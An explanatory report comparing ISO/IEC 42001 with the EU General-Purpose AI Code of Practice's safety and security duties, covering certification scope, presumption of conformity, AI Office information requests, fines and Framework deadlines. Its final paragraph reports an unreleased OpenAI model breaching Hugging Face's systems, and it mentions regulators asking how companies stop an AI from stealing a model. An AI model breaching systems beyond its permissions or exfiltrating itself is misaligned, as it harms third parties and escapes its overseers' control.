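# ISO/IEC 42001 and the Safety and Security Duties of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

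## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the Code of Practice each require

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023, and a company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it conforms. The European Commission published the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has a narrower purpose, on 10 July 2025. It gives providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market under their own name, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Only its Safety and Security Chapter deals with the most advanced models, and from here on "the Code" means that chapter alone.

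A provider that already runs an ISO/IEC 42001 management system has policies, risk assessments, audits and records in place, and will want to know how much of that it can reuse for the Code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who chaired the expert groups behind the Code, wrote in the recitals of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that a company may be able to use an international standard for the parts of the Code that the standard already covers. How much a provider can reuse therefore depends on how many parts of the Code ISO/IEC 42001 covers.

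### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system (AIMS), which consists of the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to govern its AI work. Any organisation that provides or uses products containing AI can have one, whether it trains large models or buys a chatbot. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO uses the same outline and much of the same wording in its other management system standards, so a company with a quality or information security system will find the structure familiar.

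Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to work out its role with respect to the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, list the interested parties, decide which of their requirements it will address, and set the boundary of the AIMS. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for setting an AI policy, providing resources and assigning roles. Clause 6 covers planning, mainly of risk work. Clause 7 covers support, including staff competence, communication and "documented information", ISO's term for the documents and records an organisation must control. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out the assessments it planned under clause 6. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct failures and keep improving. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) identifies this sequence as the plan-do-check-act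 cycle of older ISO standards. On the usual reading, clauses 4 to 7 are the planning, clause 8 the doing, clause 9 the checking and clause 10 the acting.

Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 is the most relevant to a comparison with the Code. The organisation first sets criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable AI risks. It then defines a process for identifying risks to its AI objectives, analysing the possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, judging the likelihood where it can, and comparing the results with the criteria. For risks that need treatment, it selects controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Designated management approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. A separate AI system impact assessment examines how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. Clause 6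 sets no limit on risk that applies to all organisations, so each organisation decides which risks are unacceptable.

Annex A is a checklist for choosing controls. It contains 38 reference controls under nine objectives, which an unsigned online summary, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, lists as policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. Mohandas explains in an introduction to the annex that an organisation need not adopt all 38. It compares its own selection with the list to check for missing controls, and adds its own where the list is insufficient. It then records which controls it applies, with reasons for inclusions and exclusions, in a Statement of Applicability. Anyone judging an AIMS from outside would benefit from asking for this document early, because it shows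 what the organisation left out.

Certification is voluntary. An accredited body audits the AIMS, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to Dhiman. The certified scope consists of the products, units and activities inside the boundary that the organisation drew under clause 4.3. Where an AIMS covers only part of a larger company, ISO/IEC define "organization" as that part and "top management" as the people who direct it. A certificate for a company's cloud products can therefore be valid even if the laboratory that trains the models is outside the certified scope.

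Four other standards come up alongside this one:

- ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for information security management systems, and companies can certify against it.
- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk.
- ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on AI system impact assessments.
- ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved its text without modification on 13 March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, so the clause numbers are the same in both versions.

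### Which models the law covers, and since when

The legal duties behind the Code come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of systemic risk as it stands after the July 2026 amendments. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for instance through products that other companies build on the model. A fault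 that causes a single customer a large financial loss does not meet this definition.

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if technical tools, indicators and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a computer. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that threshold. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, but the July 2026 text still has the original number.

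For providers of these models, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties to those that apply to general-purpose models at large:

- (a) evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
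- (c) track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities as appropriate;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company does not automatically become a provider with all of these duties just by fine-tuning someone else's model.

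The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments adopted in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this date. Under Article 113, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, Article 101 on fines for providers of general-purpose models applies only from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The Commission's powers to investigate these providers began the same day. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) refers to special rules in Article 111(3) for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. As adopted in 2024, that article gives their providers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

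### The ten Commitments and the companies that signed

The Code turns the four duties into ten Commitments, each with numbered Measures that explain how to fulfil it. Providers that have signed the Code are called Signatories.

| Commitment | What a Signatory undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, follow and update a standing account of how it assesses and limits systemic risk (the Framework) |
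| 2. Systemic risk identification | Identify the systemic risks that stem from a model and develop scenarios for each |
| 3. Systemic risk analysis | Evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release |
| 4. Systemic risk acceptance determination | Set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them with a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
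| 5. Safety mitigations | Put safeguards in place that withstand attempts to defeat them |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
| 7. Safety and Security Model Reports | Justify the release of a model to the AI Office in a Model Report, and keep the report up to date |
| 8. Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Assign responsibility for systemic risk at all levels of the organisation, with the resources to match |
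| 9. Serious incident reporting | Track, document and report serious incidents |
| 10. Additional documentation and transparency | Keep further records for the AI Office and publish summaries where needed |

Duty (a), evaluation, falls mainly under Commitment 3. Duty (b) is the broadest and falls under most of the other commitments. Commitment 9 covers duty (c), and Commitment 6 covers duty (d). Under Measure 1.2, a Signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again at identification. It must complete this process at least before it places a model on the market, and again whenever certain later changes undermine the original justification.

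The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 companies that signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and LINAGORA. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list. A provider that declines to sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

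Signing the Code also requires less of some companies than of others. The ten Commitments apply only to providers of models with systemic risk, and the Commission says there are a small number of these providers. A signatory without such a model has nothing to do under the Commitments yet.

### A standard for organisations, a code for models

ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and lets the organisation set its own criteria, while the Code governs particular models and specifies much of what providers must report, by when and to whom. Most of the gaps between them follow from these differences.

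ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own risk criteria. In its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves organisations free to combine other frameworks, other standards and their own experience. Two companies with very different ideas of tolerable risk can both conform, provided that each has criteria and applies them. Signatories to the Code also write their own criteria, but within limits. As a rule, they must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The Code's flexible terms are also tied to something outside the company. Samwald and colleagues define an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for the purpose, through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced, and they tie best practice to what providers of such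 models accept among themselves. A Signatory therefore cannot meet that definition by pointing to its own policy.

The two documents use "risk" differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and organisations assess risks that help or hinder their AI objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A delayed product launch could therefore be a major entry in an ISO risk register but would have no place in an assessment under the Code. More worryingly, an organisation whose AI objectives never mention large-scale harm to outsiders might overlook that harm in its register, although the standard's requirement to consider consequences for societies partly reduces this problem.

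The standard and the Code also cover different things. The standard applies to AI systems, and the organisation decides which of them fall within the AIMS. The Code applies to models, which a provider may build into many systems, and it covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. Although the AI Act excludes research and development that precede a model's release, Article 55 lists development among the sources of systemic risk that a provider must assess, and Measure 4.2 allows a Signatory to continue developing a model only if the risk is acceptable. A provider also cannot count on avoiding these duties by keeping a model in-house. Building the model into its own system and putting that system into service can legally count as placing the model on the market. According to the European Commission, the exception for purely internal uses does not extend to models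 with systemic risk. An AIMS that covers only released products will therefore miss models that the Code includes.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the AI policy and the necessary controls to be "available to interested parties, as appropriate". The organisation judges what is appropriate, so it can conform without sending a regulator anything. The Code requires Signatories to disclose information to the AI Office by set deadlines. For example, a Signatory must give the AI Office access to its Framework within five business days of confirming it, and must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved.

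The two documents do overlap. Commitments 1 and 8 of the Code deal with how a company organises itself, which is the standard's main subject, and the standard's impact assessment covers individual AI systems. The general contrast between the documents helps explain gaps, but finding them requires comparing each Measure with the matching clause.

### How to grade a Measure

Four questions settle how far an AIMS already does what a given Measure requires:

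1. Does ISO/IEC 42001 have a matching requirement?
2. Does the standard fix the same content, or does it leave the content to the organisation?
3. Does the requirement apply to the same object, which for the Code means all versions of the model, including unreleased ones?
4. Does the Measure require the provider to tell anyone outside, and does the standard require that too?

Based on the answers, each Measure receives one of three grades. A Measure is *covered* if ISO/IEC 42001 requires the same thing, so any organisation that conforms to the standard has already done it. It is *partly covered* if the standard requires the right kind of process but leaves open the content, object or recipient that the Code specifies. It is *not covered* if the standard requires nothing comparable.

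These grades measure what every conforming organisation must have, and a careful provider may well have more. Clause 4.2 allows an organisation to treat the AI Office as an interested party and bring the Code's requirements into the AIMS, and clause 5.2 requires the AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. An auditor could then check the Code's requirements along with everything else. This is a sensible way to organise the work, and probably the cheapest for a company that already has an AIMS. But clause 4.2 also lets the organisation decide which requirements the AIMS will address, so the certificate alone cannot show that a provider included the Code. A provider that has done more than the standard requires can prove it with its own documents.

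Measure 9.4 of the Code requires a Signatory to keep documentation of all relevant information it gathers under Commitment 9, which covers serious incidents, for at least five years. The period runs from the date of the documentation or the date of the incident, whichever is later.

The matching requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 is clause 7.5.3, on the control of documented information. It follows the common text of ISO's management system standards, which requires an organisation to address the retention and disposition of its records. That text sets no retention period, so the content is open, and an organisation that deletes incident files after two years can conform to the standard but breach the Code. The object may also differ, since clause 7.5.3 covers only records inside the AIMS, while Commitment 9 covers the entire model lifecycle. The fourth question makes no difference here, because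 Measure 9.4 covers keeping records and other Measures cover sending them. The grade is *partly covered*.

To close the gap, a provider adds a rule to its retention schedule that requires it to keep incident records for at least five years from the date of the record or the date of the incident, whichever is later. The rule applies to every model with systemic risk, whether or not the certified scope includes it. Suppose an incident happens on 1 March 2027 and the provider finishes its root cause analysis on 10 June. It must keep the analysis until at least 10 June 2032. If the investigation also uses a usage log from January 2026, the five years for that log run from the incident, so the provider must keep it until at least 1 March 2032. But a system that automatically deletes logs after twelve months would have destroyed the log before the incident happened. The Code's recitals warn of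 this problem, and a longer retention period for incident files doesn't solve it. The provider also has to decide in advance which routine logs an investigation might need and keep those for longer.

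## What a certificate is worth as evidence under the AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no special status under the AI Act. A provider of a model with systemic risk can show the certificate as evidence of certain processes to the AI Office, which can decide how much weight to give it. The Code carries more weight, because Article 55 recognises codes of practice as a way to demonstrate compliance. Neither document gives the provider a presumption of conformity, although some commentators have written that the Code does.

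### Why the Code brings no presumption of conformity

According to the European Commission, a presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities, who must then show that a product or system does not comply. Suppose the AI Office doubts that a provider tested thoroughly whether its model can help with cyberattacks. If the provider had a presumption of conformity, the AI Office would have to show what was wrong with the tests. Without one, the provider has to show that the tests were good enough.

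Article 40(1) of the AI Act gives a presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that conform to harmonised standards (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). These are European standards that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request to help apply EU law. The presumption starts only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union, and it extends only as far as the standard covers the Act's obligations. This wording suggests that the Code does not itself offer the presumption. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, wrote shortly after the Code came out that it does, and that this is a strong incentive to sign.

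Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The next sentence of the article, which grants a presumption of conformity, mentions only harmonised standards.

The best support for CSET's reading is Article 56(6) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under it, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission may then approve the code through an implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". This procedure evaluates the text of the code, not whether a particular company adheres to it. When the Commission explained the same procedure for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, it said the aim was to establish whether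 adherence adequately ensures compliance. The word "presumption" also does not appear in Article 56(6), though the Act's drafters used it where they wanted it, in Article 40 and in Article 41 for common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself.

The Commission takes the same view. In comparing standards with codes of practice, it calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards". The Code's objectives also state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. That statement alone would not refute CSET's reading, because authorities can rebut a presumption too, but together with the wording of Articles 40 and 55(2) it makes that reading hard to support.

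CSET is right that signing the Code has practical advantages. In a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), the Commission promised providers who sign and adhere to it a reduced burden and more legal certainty. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine. The Act offers no similar benefit to holders of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

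| What the provider relies on | Effect for the duties in Article 55 |
|---|---|
| A harmonised standard that covers the duty, with its reference in the Official Journal | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| Common specifications that cover the duty | Presumption of conformity, as far as the specifications cover the duty |
| The Code | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
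| Anything else, including an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone | The provider must demonstrate that its approach is adequate, and the Commission assesses it |

The last row applies to providers that decline to sign the Code and must show what the EU AI Act calls "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that one way to do this is a gap analysis comparing the provider's own measures with those in an approved code. A provider could include its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in that analysis but would still have to go through the Code Measure by Measure.

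### ISO/IEC 42001 is a European standard but not a harmonised one

The name EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 could easily lead a buyer or board member to think the standard is harmonised under the AI Act, since the names of harmonised standards also begin with EN. CEN can adopt an international standard without any request from the Commission under the Act. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems, so it asked for a new standard. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that ISO/IEC 42001 stayed out of the harmonisation work because, in May 2024, the AI Office signalled that the standard did not completely match the Act's final text.

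The new standard was called prEN 18286 in draft. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the final version, EN 18286:2026, as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. A provider of high-risk AI systems that follows the standard can now benefit from a presumption that it meets Article 17, the Act's article on quality management, to the extent that the standard covers that article.

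The British standards body BSI (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 and found nothing in the standard to match three of the article's elements: a strategy for regulatory compliance, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities. For data management, it found only optional Annex A controls. BSI also sells certification, so it has no obvious interest in understating what the standard covers. Its comparison concerns high-risk systems, but incident reporting and contact with authorities are also central to Article 55.

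EN 18286 does not solve the problem for providers of models with systemic risk, because it applies to organisations that provide AI systems, not models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an AI agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model falls under Chapter V, which contains Article 55, and the agent falls under Chapter III if it is high-risk. A company that sells a high-risk recruitment tool built on its own frontier model would need to satisfy both chapters, and EN 18286 would help it only with the tool.

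The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, all of which concern AI systems. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, supports Article 15(5), which covers high-risk systems, whereas Article 55 requires protection for the model itself and the infrastructure it runs on. None of the drafts that Nannini and colleagues reviewed supports Article 55. A provider therefore has no harmonised standard that would give it a presumption of conformity with its systemic risk duties, and the Code remains the main route that the Act recognises.

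### What the Code lets a Signatory reuse

Under recital (d) of the Code, Signatories may be able to rely on international standards, but only "to the extent they cover" the Code's provisions. The recital does not name ISO/IEC 42001 or mention certificates. A Signatory that wants to use the standard has to compare its text with each Measure and can reuse only the parts that match.

For example, a Signatory can use its ISO document control procedure to decide who files an incident record, who can change it and where it is stored, but it has to add the required five-year retention period itself. If the AI Office asks why a record is missing, a passed audit of the Signatory's document control is not an adequate answer.

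The recital also leaves open who decides whether a standard covers a provision. A Signatory will make the first judgement, but the AI Office supervises compliance and can disagree. A Signatory would be prudent to record, for each Measure, which clause it relies on and what it has added, so that the AI Office can check the reasoning.

### What a certification auditor checks

Accredited certification bodies work under two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for auditing management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI management systems, including what auditors need to know about AI. An initial audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether the organisation does what its documents describe.

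Suppose a company's procedure requires an impact assessment before every release. The auditors might pick three releases from the past year, ask for the assessments, check the dates and approvals, and question the people who wrote them. If one assessment is missing, they record a nonconformity, ISO's term for a failure to meet a requirement. The company has to correct a major nonconformity before it receives a certificate. For a minor one, the certification body only has to accept the company's plan for correcting it, so a company can hold a valid certificate with known minor failures still uncorrected.

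ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes a note that a certification audit of a management system is not a legal compliance audit. The auditors consider whether the system can ensure that the organisation meets its legal requirements, but they do not decide whether the organisation has met them. They also have no duty to test the model, for instance by repeating an evaluation or trying to break its safeguards.

All of this applies only within the certified scope, so the wording of the scope matters. Some of the Code's Signatories hold certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Microsoft announced one in March 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both scopes name products that customers use. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, including Amazon, so its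 inclusion does not show whether the auditors looked at the teams that train Amazon's own models.

Anthropic announced a certificate in January 2025. Because Anthropic trains frontier models itself, readers might assume that the certificate covers its training and research, but an announcement cannot establish that. The scope statement on the certificate can, and companies sometimes change their scope at later audits. Anyone who relies on a certificate should therefore get the current version and check:

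- which legal entities and sites it covers;
- whether it names model training and research, or only products and services;
- whether it includes models that the company has not released or uses only internally;
- which version of the Statement of Applicability the auditors used.

The word "development" in a scope statement needs clarifying, because it could mean either training a model or building an application on a finished one.

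### How far a provider can bring the Code into the audit

Schellman sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits and was the first certification body that ANAB, an American accreditation organisation, accredited for the standard. In *What to Know About the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), it says it expects organisations already aligned with the standard to meet the Code "with minimal additional lift". It finds overlap in risk management, governance, documentation, and lifecycle monitoring with incident management, and calls the Code "complementary guidance" for companies considering certification.

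ISO/IEC 42001 and the Code do overlap, but Schellman compares only their broad topics. Both require risk assessment, for instance, but only the Code requires a provider to define measurable tiers of systemic risk. The firm's first piece of practical advice is to do a gap assessment against both documents. That is sensible, but there would be less need for it if the gap were as small as predicted. Schellman also gives the wrong maximum fine. Its figure of 7% of global revenue is the Act's ceiling for prohibited AI practices, while the ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3%.

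The timing also counts against a close fit. ISO and IEC published their standard nineteen months before the Code appeared, so they could not have designed it around duties the EU had not yet adopted.

There is a better argument for the standard, which doesn't depend on how much its text overlaps with the Code. A provider can use the standard's own clauses to bring the Code into its AIMS:

1. Under clause 4.2, it lists the AI Office as an interested party, records the Code's Measures as relevant requirements, and decides that the AIMS will address them.
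2. Under clause 4.3, it extends the scope to model training, research and unreleased models.
3. Under clause 6.1.3, it adds its own controls for Measures that Annex A does not address, and enters them in the Statement of Applicability.
4. Under clause 9.2, its internal auditors check the AIMS against these added requirements as well as against the standard.

External auditors then have a reason to examine the provider's work under the Code. For example, the provider must give the AI Office access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it. If the provider confirms the Framework on Monday 5 October 2026, the deadline is Monday 12 October. Auditors can check that a procedure contains the deadline, that someone is responsible for meeting it, and that a record shows when the AI Office received access. If the provider gave access on 20 October, the auditors can record a nonconformity.

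The same auditors could confirm that the Framework contains risk tiers, that the right manager approved them and that staff applied them to the latest model. They would not decide whether the Framework is any good, since the standard gives them no benchmark for judging whether the tiers are strict enough to protect the public from systemic risk. Similarly, an auditor can verify that qualified staff completed a model evaluation before release. Someone with the right expertise would have to examine the test methods closely, and probably run the model, to find out whether the evaluation revealed everything the model can do.

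Institutional arrangements also limit a certificate's value as evidence. The provider chooses and pays the certification body, which reports its findings to the provider and not to the AI Office. The provider can also remove the Code from the AIMS later, and a certificate issued after that could look almost the same as the one before it.

Even so, the extended approach is worth the effort for a provider that already has an AIMS. Regular audits should expose missed deadlines, missing records and tasks assigned to nobody, which a provider would rather find before the AI Office does. But the benefit comes from the procedures and records, and the AI Office would learn little from the certificate unless the provider also handed over the Statement of Applicability, the audit findings and the underlying documents.

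### The AI Office's first requests for information

In August 2026, the AI Office used its formal powers over providers of general-purpose models for the first time, by sending requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August. He was in a good position to know, because he is a partner in a firm that represents providers before the AI Office. His date also fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent the requests that week. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv had already reported the requests by then.

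The requests fell into two groups, one on safety and security and one on copyright and training data. Reports also differ on how many companies were involved. Euractiv and Mondaq put the copyright group at more than 30 companies, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who gave more than 30 as the total. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, put the safety group at about 10 companies and the copyright group at about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to roughly Borak's total, so Euractiv and Mondaq probably mistook the total for the size of the copyright group.

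Virkkunen at first declined to name the recipients. In October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are both Signatories, so signing the Code does not spare a company from formal requests, though it may still help indirectly. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not write to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some for months. The AI Office regards such dialogues as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

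The safety questions Virkkunen described cover how companies prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how companies should arrange external evaluations. The table compares these subjects with what a certificate can establish. The right-hand column is an inference from Virkkunen's description of the questions.

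| Subject | What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can establish | What the provider would need to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | The provider assesses and treats AI risks within the certified scope | The protections around the model and its infrastructure, and the attackers they can withstand |
| Access for external evaluators | Nothing, unless the provider has added a requirement for it | Who tested which version of the model, with what access and for how long |
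| Recommendations from outside | The provider has a process for correcting failures in its AIMS | Each recommendation, the provider's decision and its reasons |
| Monitoring after release | The provider plans and carries out monitoring of its AIMS | What it monitors in the model's use, what it has found and how it responded |

The AI Office headed the requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, but that title is a poor guide to their legal form. Mondaq explains that a company does not have to answer a simple request about certain AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. Requests to providers of general-purpose models come under a different article. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested". The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and indicate the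 fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

Article 91 also lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Signatories should already have sent some of this. The Commission runs a secure channel for Frameworks, Model Reports and serious incident reports, which non-signatories also use to explain how they intend to comply. The AI Office could easily spot an answer that contradicts an earlier submission, so providers have good reason to keep all of these documents under the same version control.

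### What a provider risks if its evidence falls short

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, so a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. A provider with a turnover of EUR 100 million could be fined up to EUR 15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

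The Commission can impose a fine when it finds that a provider acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out:

- it infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- it failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- it failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93, such as a requirement to reduce a risk;
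- it failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

On this wording, a provider could be liable as soon as it ignores a first request. Euractiv, however, reports that the Commission sends a second request before a company risks a fine. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost a company that depends on a single flagship model more than the fine.

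None of the four grounds mentions the Code or ISO/IEC 42001. A Signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines is not fined for that alone, but the lapse may be evidence that it infringed Article 55. Losing a certificate has no direct consequence under Article 101 either. A certified provider might argue that its audited procedures show it was not negligent, but this could weaken its case if the audit records also show that managers knew about a weakness and did not fix it.

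## Setting up the Framework and assigning responsibility

Commitments 1 and 8 cover the main subject of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified provider should be able to reuse more of its AIMS for them than for the commitments on testing or protecting a model. It will still have to write much of the Framework from scratch, and it may have to take a responsibility away from a senior executive.

### What goes into the Framework

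A Signatory considers all its models when writing its Framework, including those still in development or used only internally. Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description of the Signatory's existing and planned processes and measures, and lists specific content to include.

The Framework must describe and justify the trigger points for lighter evaluations, which are quick, often automated tests that a Signatory runs between full risk assessments. These tests do not have to meet the Code's detailed rules for full evaluations. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining trigger points by time, development stage, user access, computation or "affordances", such as the tools a model can use. A provider might test a model each time training has used another quarter of the planned computation, and again before staff connect the model to the internet. The provider would also have to explain why a dangerous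 capability is unlikely to emerge unnoticed between two tests.

The Framework also contains the provider's criteria for acceptable risk, including its risk tiers, and the reasons for them. For each tier, the provider outlines the safety and security mitigations it would need once a model reaches that tier, so it has to think about safeguards for models that do not exist yet.

For each risk with tiers, the provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other providers, but it has to state its assumptions and uncertainties. Suppose a provider's best model is in tier 2 for cyberattacks, and the provider sees a 20% chance of reaching tier 3 within six months and a 60% chance within twelve. If the tier 3 safeguards take nine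 months to build, there is a substantial chance that the model will be ready before they are, so management can see from the forecast that work on them has to start now.

The provider must state in the Framework whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decisions to develop, release or use a model and, if so, through what process. The results of independent external evaluations do not count as such input. The provider must also describe who is responsible for systemic risk and how it updates and approves the Framework.

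### Deadlines for confirming, sharing and reassessing

A Signatory must confirm its Framework both within four weeks of notifying the Commission under Article 52(1) of the AI Act that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The Framework is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The Signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to it.

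Suppose a provider notifies the Commission on 6 September 2027 and plans to release its model on 11 October. It must confirm the Framework by the earlier of two dates: 4 October, four weeks after notification, or 27 September, two weeks before release. If the provider postpones the release until December, the deadline moves only one week, from 27 September to 4 October, because the four-week limit still applies.

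Article 52(1), as adopted in 2024, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company that plans a training run above 10^25 FLOP could therefore need a confirmed Framework within about six weeks, even if it does not expect to release the model for a year.

After release, the Signatory must reassess the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. The Code's examples include major changes in how the company develops models, safeguards that have become less effective, and serious incidents or near misses, including those involving similar models at other companies, that suggest a model's risks are not acceptable.

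Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrate several of these grounds. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also found that another model, Astra, may have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company then began rewriting its main internal safety document. Other Signatories with similar models had reason to check whether their own Frameworks were still adequate.

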